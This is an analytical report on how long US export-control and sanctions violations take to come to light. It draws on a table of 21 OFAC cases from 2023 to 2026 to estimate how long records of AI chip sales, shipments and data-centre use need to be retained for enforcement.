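# How Long Export-Control and Sanctions Violations Take to Come to Light

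## US export-control and sanctions enforcement, and the records AI chips leave

The United States restricts foreign trade through export controls and sanctions. Export controls restrict moving particular goods, software and technology out of the country and, for some goods, from one foreign country to another. Sanctions restrict dealings with particular people, companies and governments, whatever the goods. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers and enforces export controls, and the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) does the same for sanctions. Both agencies build their cases largely from documents, but a violation can stay hidden for years, during which the companies involved may discard their files. How long anyone should keep the records of an AI chip therefore depends partly on how long violations stay hidden.

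### What each law forbids

BIS began restricting exports of advanced AI chips in October 2022. A company breaks export-control law if it ships controlled Nvidia chips to a customer in China without a BIS licence, but BIS does license some of this trade. EconoTimes (2026), citing US records, reports that BIS approved licences for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, though the entries are marked "Approved, not shipped". Finding a restricted chip in Shenzhen is therefore not enough to prove a violation. An investigator still has to show which chip it is, who sent it and whether a licence covered it.

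Sanctions turn on the buyer. OFAC publishes a list of "Specially Designated Nationals", with whom Americans may do almost no business. A US company that sells a server to a firm on that list commits a violation even if the server is an ordinary one that anybody else could buy freely. (BIS has its own roster, the Entity List, of foreign parties to whom exporters may not send certain goods without a licence. A buyer can be on both lists, and one sale can break both laws.)

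The controls on AI chips rest on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), and BIS details them in its Export Administration Regulations. Most sanctions programmes rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA). ECRA applies to more than the original exporter. The U.S. Code's *§ 4819. Penalties* prohibits anyone from buying, storing, financing, reselling or using an exported item while knowing that a violation has occurred in connection with it. A data-centre operator who knowingly runs smuggled chips may therefore commit a new violation long after the shipment, and the operator's own files would contain the evidence.

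The controls widened again on 19 November 2026, when BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient belongs to a US-headquartered company and the exporter meets certain reporting requirements. They also need one to send the chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will supply a significant volume of computing to companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for a significant volume as 12 million units of "total processing performance", BIS's measure of a chip's computing capacity. That is roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

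This second change matters for record-keeping because an operator can now need a licence when its customers change, even if its chips stay where they are, and shipping papers cannot reveal that kind of violation. BIS had held since 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Morrison Foerster notes that BIS also makes "contestable assertions" about the legal status of data centres that served such customers before the rule, so past conduct may be at issue too.

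### When the Justice Department prosecutes

BIS and OFAC can impose civil penalties, but only the Justice Department brings criminal cases, in which it must prove that the defendant broke the law wilfully. The civil provisions of ECRA and IEEPA do not require wilfulness, so a company can owe a large fine for an honest mistake. The same conduct can lead to both civil and criminal cases. OFAC may refer a matter to prosecutors and still impose its own penalty.

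The investigation of Megaspeed, a Singaporean company, shows how a case passes from the Commerce Department to the Justice Department. According to a joint statement (Department of Commerce and Department of Justice, 2026), Commerce noticed suspicious activity through its own monitoring and opened an investigation in 2024. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. The next month, BIS agents and Singaporean officials inspected the company's site and interviewed its chief executive, and the Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. The statement, dated 16 November 2026, announced no charges against the company.

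### From investigation to penalty

A BIS case starts with an investigation. ECRA allows agents to demand books and records, issue subpoenas, seize goods and check on a shipment after it has arrived. If the evidence holds up, BIS issues a formal complaint called a charging letter. *Part 766*, the BIS regulation that governs these proceedings, requires the letter to set out the essential facts and the rules at issue. The company has 30 days to answer and may demand a hearing before an administrative law judge, who recommends a decision to the Under Secretary of Commerce for Industry and Security.

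A company can also settle before BIS formally charges it. In that case, BIS drafts a proposed charging letter, the two sides sign an agreement, and the Assistant Secretary for Export Enforcement issues an order that closes the case. The public can see these documents only after the case closes. If BIS fears that a violation is imminent, it can issue a temporary denial order without waiting for these steps or giving advance notice. The order can cut a company off from US exports for up to 180 days, and BIS can renew it.

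OFAC decides cases without a judge, at least under IEEPA. The agency gathers facts, often by administrative subpoena, and then chooses among the responses in its *Economic Sanctions Enforcement Guidelines* (2009). It may close the matter, or send a cautionary letter that expresses concern without deciding whether a violation took place. It may also issue a finding of violation, which records the breach but carries no fine. If it wants a fine, it sends a pre-penalty notice with the alleged violations and a proposed amount. The company can contest both in writing before OFAC issues the final penalty notice. Under federal regulations (eCFR), either side may open settlement talks.

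A criminal case has further stages. Agents can ask a judge for search warrants, and prosecutors who want a quick arrest can file a complaint, a sworn account of the facts that a judge reviews. To take a serious charge to trial, prosecutors normally need an indictment from a grand jury, a panel of citizens that hears their evidence in private. A defendant who has agreed to plead guilty will often waive indictment and be charged by an "information", which needs only the prosecutor's signature. Courts may keep an indictment sealed until the arrest, so the public can learn of a charge some time after its date. A plea or trial follows, and then sentencing if the defendant is convicted. The government must begin any of these proceedings, civil or criminal, within a fixed number of years of the violation, called the limitation period.

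### What a violation can cost

BIS can fine a company up to $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, according to its *Penalties* page. Under IEEPA, OFAC can fine up to $377,700 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, according to the copy of the regulation at CustomsMobile. Both fixed sums date from January 2025. Agencies normally raise them each year with inflation, but a government shutdown kept the October 2025 price index from being published, and Vought (2026), in *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*, told agencies to keep using the old figures.

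The fixed sums hardly matter for AI chips, because the maximum fine is twice the transaction's value once that value passes about $190,000, and a single eight-chip AI server can cost more than that. A $10 million sale exposes the seller to a fine of up to $20 million. Investigators therefore need sales records both to prove the violation and to calculate the maximum fine. OFAC generally determines a transaction's value from invoices, bills of lading and customs declarations.

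Both statutes carry the same criminal penalties, up to $1 million per violation and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. BIS can also deny a company its export privileges, for up to ten years after certain convictions. Other businesses then cannot take part with that company in any transaction subject to the export regulations, which could well be worse than the fine for a firm that depends on American chips. Pending legislation could raise the maximum fines, according to CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026).

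### Why companies report themselves

Many cases begin with a voluntary self-disclosure, in which a company reports its own violation before the agency learns of it. The main incentive is that OFAC then cuts the base penalty, the figure from which it starts its calculation, by at least half. In a case it considers egregious, the base for that $10 million sale would drop from $20 million to $10 million. In an ordinary case, the base after a disclosure is half the value of the transaction, currently capped at $188,850 per violation, based on figures in PolicyRisk's *Treasury Raises Sanctions Fines to Keep Up with Inflation*.

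Two of the discount's conditions concern timing and records. The company's report must reach OFAC before or when any federal, state or local agency discovers the violation or a closely similar one. If a bank has blocked the payment and reports it as the law requires, the company gets no credit for a disclosure, even if it wrote to OFAC first. The company's report must also be materially complete. A company that finds an old violation after deleting the sales files may have trouble meeting that condition, so keeping records longer can save the company money as well as help investigators.

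BIS also reduces penalties for self-disclosure. It has added guidance, described in WTTL's *Axelrod Clarifies Self-Disclosure Policy*, that counts a deliberate decision not to disclose a significant violation against the company. The guidance came from Matt Axelrod, then the Commerce official in charge of export enforcement. The Justice Department has since made its own terms more generous. Steptoe's *DOJ Confirms New Corporate Enforcement Policy Applies to Export Control* explains that, under a March 2026 policy, a company that discloses a violation, cooperates fully and corrects the problem can presume that prosecutors will decline the case. Previously, it could expect a non-prosecution agreement.

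Companies that disclose their own violations can still face civil penalties. *DOJ's National Security Division Issues First Declination Under New Corporate Enforcement Policy* (Rosenbaum, Townsend and colleagues, 2026) describes a non-US company that reported its own violations and escaped prosecution, but BIS still fined it $36 million over exports to a Chinese party on the Entity List. The law firm Troutman concludes from another settlement that BIS will fine companies that come forward if the case involves a policy priority such as semiconductors. It adds that companies may prefer to deal with violations internally if the government punishes disclosure more harshly. Some violations that companies would have reported might then come to light much later, or not at all.

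### The records a chip leaves

A chip record is any record of an AI chip's sale, shipment, resale, location or use. Investigators could want any of these five kinds, and no single party holds them all.

| Chip record | What it can show | Who holds it today |
|---|---|---|
| Sales and shipping papers | The buyer, price, date and declared destination | Chipmaker, server maker, distributor and freight company; the government has the export declarations |
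| Serial numbers | That a chip found in one place is the chip somebody sold in another | Chipmaker and server maker; often the data centre too |
| Resale records | Who owned the chip after the first sale | Each reseller, often outside the United States |
| Location checks | Whether the chip was at its declared site on a given day | BIS, for the sites its agents have visited |
| Usage logs | Who ran work on the chip, when and how much | The data-centre or cloud operator |

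Sales and shipping papers are the most dependable of these, because they are ordinary business records and the export regulations require companies to keep many of them. They become scarcer with every resale. A chipmaker knows its direct customer and perhaps the customer's customer, but a third or fourth owner may appear only in the files of a small trading company abroad. US investigators may need a foreign government's help to see those files, as they had in Singapore. A serial number can link the original sale to a later owner if someone recorded it at both points.

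Today, agents mostly check the location of exported chips by visiting the site and looking for the hardware. A visit gives persuasive evidence of whether the hardware is there that day, but little evidence of whether it is there a month later. BIS also requires exporters of certain high-performance computers to file reports after shipping them to some destinations. A newer idea is to check location remotely. The chip would exchange signals with servers at known places, and the delay in its replies would limit how far away it could be. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in 2025, proposed requiring some form of location verification for exported AI chips. Nvidia has developed location-verification software that customers can choose to install.

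Cloud operators already record which account used which machines, because they have to send bills and fix faults, but they can alter or delete these records. A log designed for enforcement is still only a proposal. The chip itself would write the log, which would resist tampering and contain enough detail to distinguish the training of a large model from other uses. The November 2026 rule makes operators' existing records more valuable, because whether a data centre has crossed the threshold depends on how much computing it supplied and to whom, and those records are the obvious place to find out.

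Investigators can subpoena these records only if they still exist, and until someone suspects a violation, nobody has a particular reason to save them. If a cloud operator deletes its usage logs after a year and investigators first hear of a suspicious customer in the third year, the invoices may survive, but the logs that showed what the customer did with the chips will be gone. A useful retention period (the minimum time a record must be kept) therefore depends on how many years usually pass before someone suspects a violation.

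## The dates in an enforcement case and the lags between them

To say how long a violation took to come to light, one has to choose a starting date and an end date, and a single enforcement case can have several of each. Six matter here:

- First violation: the day of the earliest illegal sale, shipment, payment or service.
- Last violation: the day of the latest one. Many cases cover years of repeated dealings.
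- Discovery by the company: the day its compliance staff learn of the violation.
- Discovery by the government: the day any agency learns of it, including one with no power to punish it.
- Formal start of the case: the first official step against the company or person, such as a BIS charging letter, an OFAC pre-penalty notice or an indictment. A company that settles early may never receive one, and the start of the agency's inquiry is then the nearest substitute.
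- Public outcome: the day a charge, penalty or settlement becomes public. In a criminal case, an indictment can supply both this date and the formal start.

The discovery lag is the time from a violation to its discovery by the company or the government, and the enforcement lag is the time from a violation to the public outcome. Either can be measured from the first violation or the last. Outsiders can usually measure the enforcement lag more easily, because OFAC announces violations and penalties only after it has finished investigating (Berkowitz, Lezama and Nackley, 2026, *Sanctions, reputational losses and salience*).

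### Nasdaq and the Armenian Stock Exchange

In February 2008 Nasdaq, the New York company that runs stock exchanges, bought a Swedish firm that owned the Armenian Stock Exchange. One of the exchange's 35 members was Mellat Armenia, a subsidiary of an Iranian state-owned bank. The exchange matched the bank with other banks for overnight loans and currency trades. According to OFAC (2023), these dealings became violations only on 26 December 2012, when US sanctions on Iran began to cover the foreign subsidiaries of American companies.

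OFAC counted 151 violations, the first on 28 December 2012 and the last on 3 September 2014. They had a face value of almost $228 million, and the exchange earned about $16,000 on them. Nasdaq recognised the problem in September 2014 and reported itself to OFAC that year. The government knew by 5 November at the latest, when Nasdaq told the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, that its latest quarterly report disclosed Iran-related dealings (*Notice of Disclosure in Quarterly Report on Form 10-Q*, 2014).

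According to Nasdaq's annual report for 2022, OFAC's inquiry began in 2016, and OFAC told the company in early 2021 that it was considering a fine. OFAC announced a settlement of $4.04 million on 8 December 2023. The table treats the 2016 inquiry as the formal start and gives the years between each pair of dates, as a range where only the month or year is known.

| From | To last violation | To company's discovery | To government's discovery | To OFAC's inquiry | To settlement |
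|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First violation | 1.7 | 1.7–1.8 | 1.7–1.9 | 3.0–4.0 | 10.9 |
| Last violation | | under 0.1 | under 0.2 | 1.3–2.3 | 9.3 |
| Company's discovery | | | under 0.2 | 1.3–2.3 | 9.2–9.3 |
| Government's discovery | | | | 1.2–2.3 | 9.1–9.3 |
| OFAC's inquiry | | | | | 6.9–7.9 |

The Nasdaq case took less than a month or 10.9 years, depending on which dates are compared. The longer figure is the enforcement lag from the first violation, but the government already knew about the violations for at least nine of those years, so the case is not evidence that sanctions violations stay hidden for a decade. The case could stay open so long partly because Nasdaq signed a tolling agreement, a promise not to count a stated stretch of time towards the limitation period.

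A wrong starting date can distort the result just as much. Berkowitz and colleagues place the violations between 2008 and 2014. Counting from the purchase in 2008 would give an enforcement lag of nearly 16 years, about five years longer than the lag based on OFAC's dates. They also write that the investigation was confidential until December 2023, and that they found no mention of a possible OFAC fine in Nasdaq's filings from the year before. The negotiations may have been private, but one of those filings, the annual report for 2022, describes both the inquiry and the possible fine. Nasdaq had also disclosed its self-report in its annual report for 2014.

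Even the date of the company's discovery is open to argument. A risk questionnaire in July 2012 recorded that Mellat Armenia traded on the exchange, and the subsidiary confirmed that an Iranian state bank owned it. Another questionnaire reached Nasdaq's compliance and legal staff in the United States in 2013, but they apparently did not understand what it meant. The compliance staff had the facts within about a year of the first violation but took about another year to understand that the facts amounted to a violation, and either date could count as discovery. The table uses the later one because a company is unlikely to stop deleting files over a problem it has not recognised.

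### How violations come to light

How a violation surfaces affects how long discovery takes and who learns of it first. Reports from banks should be the fastest route. A bank that blocks or rejects a payment because of sanctions must tell OFAC within 10 business days and attach documents such as invoices or bills of lading, according to OFAC's *If I reject a transaction or block property*. But the bank has to notice something first, and a smuggler who pays through a shell company with an innocent name may never trigger a report. One rejected payment can also lead investigators to older payments that went through, which took longer to discover.

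If a company audits each part of its business every three years, violations will go undiscovered for an average of about 18 months, even if the auditors miss nothing. The government then learns of a violation only if the company reports it. Reporting can be quick. According to Mondaq, lawyers for Unicat, a Texas catalyst company, filed self-disclosures within a month of the company discovering its violations. OFAC has since made filing easier with an online portal, which Appel (2026) reported in February, but the portal does not help companies find violations.

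When one company buys another, the new owner may find violations that the old managers missed or hid. The lag then depends on when someone buys the business, which could be years after the violation. Schlumberger, an oilfield services company, acquired the equipment maker Cameron on 1 April 2016 and discovered sanctions violations in its post-acquisition review. Torres Trade Law notes that Cameron notified OFAC in June 2017, about 14 months after the purchase. Checks before or just after a purchase can also come too early to find violations. OFAC faulted Nasdaq for failing to screen the Armenian exchange's members, but a screening in 2008 would have revealed only a risk, because the violations began almost five years later.

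The lag can be very short when a whistleblower reports a violation, because whistleblowers may see it happen. Some will wait until they have changed jobs or feel safe. National Law Review's *OFAC Whistleblowing* describes a process in which the informant consults a lawyer, gathers emails and other documents, and submits a tip through the lawyer to OFAC, the SEC or FinCEN, the Treasury's financial-crime bureau. A whistleblower who has kept copies can supply evidence that the company has since deleted.

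Government inspections abroad depend on the number of agents available and on the host country's cooperation. Agents who visit a data centre soon after delivery can discover missing chips within months. If they first visit three years later, they may find the same empty racks but cannot tell from them when the chips left.

Violations uncovered by journalists or product teardowns will probably tend to be older. A reporter usually needs a source, a leak or a trail of trade data, and these take time to appear. Publication informs the company and the government on the same day, but it also warns the people responsible, who may start deleting files before an agency asks for them. In a teardown, a laboratory opens a product and identifies the chips inside, so the lag includes the time it took to build the product and for the laboratory to obtain one. The markings on a chip may identify its maker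 and rough production date, but tracing the sale can require invoices that are several years old.

In *Going Fishing versus Hunting Whales* (2020), the political scientists Early and Preble studied OFAC's enforcement from 2003 to 2018, including how its cases originate. They found that OFAC moved from a "fishing" strategy of many cases and small fines to a "whale-hunting" strategy of few cases and enormous fines. OFAC averaged 90 enforcement actions a year from 2003 to 2008 and 20 a year from 2009 to 2016.

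Early argues in CNAS's *Deterrence and Disclosure* (2019) that large fines, combined with leniency for self-disclosure, encourage companies to report violations that OFAC may not have discovered. Self-disclosures led to most of OFAC's first eight enforcement actions of 2023, according to the National Law Review (2023). If Early is right, the average lag among published cases could rise as enforcement improves, because companies would report old violations that used to stay hidden.

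### Which interval matters for keeping records

A retention period should last at least from the creation of the oldest record investigators will need until its holder is first told to preserve it. Once BIS or another agency has requested a record, even informally, the export regulations forbid the company to destroy it without that agency's written permission. If the company complies, the case can then continue for years without investigators losing more records.

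The oldest record investigators need may predate the first violation, because they often want to show what a company knew beforehand. OFAC's account of what Nasdaq knew relies partly on the July 2012 questionnaire, from five months before the first violation. If OFAC first asked for documents when its inquiry began in 2016, Nasdaq had to keep that questionnaire for roughly three and a half to four and a half years. If Nasdaq stopped deleting relevant files as soon as it recognised the problem, a retention period of a little over two years was enough. A retention period based on the enforcement lag would have been 11 years.

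Nasdaq had also sold most of its stake in the Armenian business in 2015, before the inquiry began. A sale like this can put records outside a US company's control even if nobody deletes them.

Different records in one case need to survive for different lengths of time. Suppose a distributor ships AI servers in January 2024, a data centre runs them for a prohibited customer throughout 2026, and BIS demands both companies' records in January 2028. To meet that demand, the distributor needs to have kept its invoice for four years, and the data centre needs to have kept its usage logs for one to two years.

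Ending the interval at discovery can understate how long records need to be kept. A company that finds a violation has good reason to keep the evidence, but some companies will say nothing and may let it be deleted. Suppose a chip distributor learns after one year that a customer has smuggled its servers into China, stays silent, and deletes its sales files after three years under its normal policy. BIS hears of the smuggling in the fifth year and sends a subpoena. Judged by the one-year discovery lag, a three-year retention period looks generous, but the company would have had to keep the files for five years to still have them when the subpoena arrived.

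Federal law makes it a crime to destroy records to obstruct an investigation, even one that has not begun. But prosecutors must prove that intent, and a company can say it deleted the files on its normal schedule. BIS has warned that companies cannot avoid deciding whether to self-disclose by declining to investigate, the National Law Review reports. A company that never investigates may have no discovery date at all, which is another reason not to measure lags from that date. Because a company that hides a violation may also ignore retention rules, copies held by chipmakers, freight companies and banks are especially valuable.

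The interval also should not end when the government discovers the violation, because an agency can know about it for some time before asking the company for anything. IMG Academy, a Florida sports school, took payments from parents on OFAC's sanctions list. When it disclosed this, OFAC gave it no credit for a voluntary disclosure because an investigation was already open, according to the National Law Review. OFAC's guidelines also imply that it sometimes closes an investigation without the company ever knowing of it, in which case the company can lawfully continue deleting old files.

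Commerce opened its Megaspeed investigation between four and 17 months before it asked Nvidia for sales records. Companies could have deleted any records whose retention periods ended during that wait. An agency can reduce this risk by asking sooner, but a suspect who receives a request may destroy evidence or move the chips. Asking a chipmaker or a bank first is safer. A demand binds only the company that receives it, so the wait may end on a different day for each company that holds records.

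Agencies seldom publish the date of their first demand, so it usually has to be estimated from dates they do publish. The demand rarely comes before the government discovers the violation, and it almost always comes before the public outcome. In the Nasdaq case, the discovery and the public outcome are about nine years apart, so the enforcement lag alone is a poor guide to how long records must last.

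## How long OFAC sanctions cases have taken

In 21 sanctions cases that OFAC resolved between December 2023 and October 2026, the median enforcement lag was 7.2 years from the first violation and 3.8 years from the last. Nobody appears to have published an estimate of this lag, so both medians come from the dates of individual cases.

A larger study would naturally start with Preble and Early's *OFAC Enforcement Action Data Set* (2021), which covers all of OFAC's enforcement actions and findings of violation from 2003 to November 2023. Its catalogue entry does not list its fields, so it is unclear whether it records violation dates. Berkowitz and colleagues used a version that runs to the end of 2023. They drew on it for the date and size of each penalty, the nature of the violation and how egregious it was, but they do not mention violation dates. If the dataset lacks them, a researcher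 could add them from OFAC's releases and measure the lags in two decades of cases instead of three years.

### The sample

The sample contains every OFAC penalty or settlement since January 2023 for which an OFAC notice or a law firm's summary gave at least the years of the first and last violation. It includes one of OFAC's 17 public actions in 2023, two of 12 in 2024 and ten of 14 in 2025, plus eight from 2026. The totals for 2023 to 2025 come from Sidley's *Five Key Takeaways From 2025 U.S. Sanctions Enforcement*.

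The sample has few cases from 2023 and 2024 because it relies on law firms' annual reviews. Morrison Foerster's *U.S. Sanctions Enforcement* (2024) and its 2025 successor describe what companies did but seldom give dates. OFAC's own releases probably contain most of the missing dates. For 2025, Paul, Weiss' *Economic Sanctions and Anti-Money Laundering Developments* covers all 14 actions, but the sample excludes four because the review does not clearly date the start and end of the violations. With so few earlier cases, the sample cannot show whether OFAC has become faster or slower.

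The lags below run from the middle of the month where a source gives only a month, and from the middle of the year where it gives only a year. Gracetown and Pegasus also broke reporting rules, but their dates cover only the forbidden dealings.

| Case | First violation | Last violation | Announced | Years from first | Years from last | Self-disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq | 28 Dec 2012 | 3 Sep 2014 | 8 Dec 2023 | 10.9 | 9.3 | Yes |
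| Aiotec | 2015 | 2019 | 3 Dec 2024 | 9.4 | 5.4 | No |
| SkyGeek | Jan 2024 | Mar 2024 | 31 Dec 2024 | 1.0 | 0.8 | Partly |
| Haas Automation | 2019 | 2022 | 17 Jan 2025 | 5.5 | 2.5 | No |
| GVA Capital | Apr 2018 | May 2021 | 12 Jun 2025 | 7.2 | 4.1 | No |
| Unicat | 2016 | 2021 | 16 Jun 2025 | 9.0 | 4.0 | Yes |
| Key Holding | Jan 2022 | Jul 2023 | 2 Jul 2025 | 3.5 | 2.0 | Yes |
| Interactive Brokers | 15 Jul 2016 | 31 Jan 2024 | 15 Jul 2025 | 9.0 | 1.5 | Yes |
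| Fracht | May 2022 | May 2022 | 3 Sep 2025 | 3.3 | 3.3 | No |
| ShapeShift | 2016 | 2018 | 22 Sep 2025 | 9.2 | 7.2 | No |
| IPI Partners | Apr 2018 | 2022 | 2 Dec 2025 | 7.6 | 3.4 | Not stated |
| Gracetown | Apr 2018 | May 2020 | 4 Dec 2025 | 7.6 | 5.6 | No |
| Exodus | Oct 2017 | Jan 2019 | 16 Dec 2025 | 8.2 | 6.9 | No |
| IMG Academy | 2018 | 2022 | 12 Feb 2026 | 7.6 | 3.6 | No |
| Individual (Syria) | Jan 2018 | Dec 2021 | 25 Feb 2026 | 8.1 | 4.2 | No |
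| TradeStation | Jun 2021 | Jun 2022 | 17 Mar 2026 | 4.8 | 3.8 | Yes |
| Adani Enterprises | Nov 2023 | Jun 2025 | 18 May 2026 | 2.5 | 0.9 | No |
| Rice Lake | Jun 2019 | Nov 2021 | 12 Aug 2026 | 7.2 | 4.7 | Yes |
| Individual (Iran) | Jun 2019 | Jul 2021 | 10 Sep 2026 | 7.2 | 5.2 | Not stated |
| Pegasus | Sep 2023 | Feb 2024 | 9 Oct 2026 | 3.1 | 2.6 | No |
| Bank of America | 18 Sep 2021 | 24 Apr 2025 | 13 Oct 2026 | 5.1 | 1.5 | Not stated |

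### The lags

| Enforcement lag in years | Shortest | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From first violation | 1.0 | 4.8 | 7.2 | 8.2 | 10.9 |
| From last violation | 0.8 | 2.5 | 3.8 | 5.2 | 9.3 |

Six cases have at least one date given only as a year. Depending on the true dates, the median time from the last violation could be between 3.5 and 4.1 years, but the median from the first would stay at about 7.2. Leaving out Nasdaq, the longest case, barely changes the medians, which are then 7.2 years from the first violation and 3.7 from the last.

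In 15 of the 21 cases, the first violation was more than five years old when OFAC announced the outcome, though in Bank of America's case it was only 25 days past five years. In five cases, and probably a sixth (Aiotec), even the last violation was more than five years old.

Reports of five cases mention a tolling agreement: Nasdaq, Aiotec, Gracetown, IMG Academy and the individual who worked in Syria. JD Supra reports the agreement for Aiotec, a German company that had an Australian plastics plant shipped to Iran, and Bass, Berry & Sims' *OFAC Enforcement Update* (2026) reports the one for IMG Academy. In all five, the first violation was at least seven years old when the case ended. More cases may have had agreements, because short notices and summaries may leave them out. OFAC does have a reason to mention an agreement, since it treats signing one as cooperation, but the benefit to the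 signer can be small. Mondaq's *OFAC Imposes $7.1 Million Penalty on Gracetown Inc. for Sanctions Violations* notes that OFAC counted Gracetown's agreement in its favour and still did not reduce the penalty.

### Self-disclosure and type of business

The sample shows little sign that cases end sooner when companies report themselves, even though self-reporting saves OFAC the work of finding the violation.

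| Group | Cases | Median years from first | Median years from last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-disclosed | 6 | 8.1 | 3.9 |
| Not self-disclosed | 11 | 7.6 | 4.1 |
| Financial companies | 8 | 7.9 | 3.9 |
| Sellers of goods | 5 | 7.2 | 4.0 |
| Freight and logistics companies | 3 | 3.3 | 2.6 |

These groups are too small for differences of a few months to be meaningful. Some cases also don't fit their labels neatly. Haas, a machine-tool maker, reported its violations, but OFAC did not accept the report as a voluntary self-disclosure. Adani, an Indian conglomerate, volunteered the findings of its internal investigation, but only after public reports had exposed the problem.

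Bank of America is the only bank in the table, so the financial group also includes brokers, investment firms, cryptocurrency companies and Nasdaq. The group's lags are close to those of the five companies that sold goods (Aiotec, SkyGeek, Haas, Unicat and Rice Lake). These five most resemble a chip exporter, and their lags from the first violation range from 1.0 to 9.4 years. With so few cases, the range is more informative than the median.

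The freight cases were shorter mainly because the violations were brief. Fracht's case involved a single charter contract in May 2022 (OFAC, 2025). Pegasus helped import one machine from a sanctioned supplier over about five months (OFAC, *Settlement Agreement*, 2026).

### How much of the time came before discovery

Only three of the 21 cases have a usable date for when the company discovered the problem. Nasdaq recognised its problem 1.7 years after the first violation, Adani after 1.6 years, and Rice Lake, a Wisconsin maker of industrial scales, after about 2.4 years. The median is 1.7 years, but three cases are too few to make that figure very reliable.

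All three companies discovered their violations at about the time the violations ended, presumably because the discovery ended them. Most of the enforcement lag came after discovery for Nasdaq and Rice Lake, but not for Adani.

Rice Lake's case was small and the company cooperated, but the settlement came almost five years after the company received a tip about the violations. Willkie's *Wisconsin-based company settles Iran-related apparent violations* (2026) reports that Rice Lake's Italian subsidiary filled eight orders, worth about $121,500, for a distributor in the United Arab Emirates, knowing that the goods would end up in Iran. Rice Lake received the tip in late 2021, stopped the sales, investigated and reported itself. OFAC announced a settlement of $60,764 in August 2026. Neither concealment nor a fight over a large fine can explain the delay, but OFAC may have had more urgent cases.

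For the other 18 cases, the length of the violations is a rough substitute for the discovery lag. The median length across the whole sample is 2.1 years. This measure is too short if a company stopped for unrelated reasons years before anybody noticed, and too long if it continued after learning that something was wrong.

According to Mr. Sanctions' *October 13, 2026* (2026), Bank of America learned in March 2022 that a directory its systems used to route payments included sanctioned Russian banks, but OFAC's count of 475 violations runs to April 2025. The violations came from four separate problems, so the later ones may have had nothing to do with the directory. Because the company could have found each problem in a different year, a single discovery date would misdescribe a case like this.

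### Violations that continued for years

Torres Trade Law's *OFAC Enforcement Spotlight* (2025) dates the 12,367 violations by Interactive Brokers, an American online broker, to between 15 July 2016 and 31 January 2024. They continued for seven and a half of the nine years before the settlement, so the lag to settlement is one of the longest when measured from the first violation but one of the shortest from the last.

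The company served more than 200 customers in Iran, Cuba, Syria and Crimea from 2016 to 2021. Paul, Weiss explains that the company tried to block connections from those places by IP address, but a technical bug and gaps in its coverage of Crimea let some through. The company did not adequately audit or test the system. The settlement also covered later violations, including transfers to sanctioned Russian banks in 2022 and trades in the securities of restricted Chinese companies from 2022 to 2024. The violations involving customers in the four sanctioned places had ended three and a half to four and a half years before the settlement, which is a better measure of how long that part of the case took than the 1.5 years in the table.

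Throughout, the broker held account data and internet addresses indicating where those customers were. A cloud operator might hold similar data on the people who rent its chips. OFAC counted 254 occasions on which support staff at Exodus, which makes software for holding cryptocurrency, had helped users who said they were in Iran. Exodus's evidence of those users' locations presumably included support messages, and even the newest were almost seven years old when it settled. ShapeShift, a cryptocurrency exchange, had stopped operating by the time it settled over transactions from 2016 to 2018. A company that is winding down may have neither the money nor the staff to maintain its old logs.

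Wells Fargo's 2023 settlement involved a violation that continued after a change of owner. According to Morrison Foerster, another American bank had built customised software for a European bank, knowing that the European bank would use it for dealings with sanctioned countries and people. After Wells Fargo acquired the American bank, the European bank went on using technology that Wells Fargo hosted, and Wells Fargo had no regular process for confirming that the European bank screened its transactions for sanctions. OFAC attributed much of the conduct to a mid-level manager in the acquired business and found that Wells Fargo had failed to identify it for years after the purchase. The case is not in the table because Morrison Foerster does not date the violations.

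Discovery took most of the time in that case, even though the company was hosting the system involved. A data-centre operator could be in a similar position if it takes over another operator's customers without checking what they run.

Equipment sellers can also commit new violations after the original sale. Haas gave a Russian distributor codes for several sanctioned users from 2019 to 2022. Without such codes, the machines would eventually have shut down. Sales records alone would not have revealed that Haas provided them.

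### Slow cooperation

GVA Capital, a San Francisco venture capital firm, had worked with the Russian oligarch Suleiman Kerimov since 2016, when he invested $20 million in an American company through an entity in Guernsey. OFAC put Kerimov on its sanctions list in April 2018. Lawyers then wrongly advised GVA that the Guernsey entity's property was not blocked, but they also warned that Kerimov could not take part, directly or indirectly, in any sale or transfer of the shares. GVA still tried several times to sell or distribute the shares, working through Kerimov's nephew, who it knew was his representative.

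GVA's violations ended in May 2021, and OFAC imposed a penalty of about $216 million, the legal maximum, in June 2025. GVA had failed to answer OFAC's subpoena fully and on time, which probably accounts for some of the four-year gap. GVA also never settled, and OFAC issued a penalty notice instead. According to Sidley, this was one of three penalty notices OFAC issued in 2025, up from one in each of the previous two years.

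OFAC's evidence that GVA knew whose money it was managing included senior managers' dealings with Kerimov and his nephew before the listing. The relationship began in 2016, about two years before the first violation and about nine years before the penalty.

IPI Partners, a private equity firm, settled six months later over investments made for the same oligarch through the same nephew. The two cases may have come from one inquiry. If so, the 21 rows in the sample are not fully independent.

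The 2026 case with the longest lag between first violation and settlement involved an unnamed American who helped manage four Syrian property companies while living abroad. OFAC counted 20 violations between January 2018 and December 2021, such as approving budgets and signing financial statements. OFAC (2026) states that the person stopped only after receiving a subpoena. The subpoena therefore probably arrived around the end of 2021, about four years after the first counted violation, and the investigation and settlement took another four years. The person cooperated little until OFAC sent a pre-penalty notice, then hired new lawyers, cooperated better and settled for $3.8 million, after the United States had lifted the sanctions on Syria.

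The true lag in this case may be much longer than 8.1 years. The person had held senior roles in these companies since the mid-2000s, and in 2011 the United States banned Americans from providing services to Syria. If the same work broke the law from then on, the lag from the first violation is more than 14 years. OFAC may have left out the earlier years because the time limit for penalising those violations had passed.

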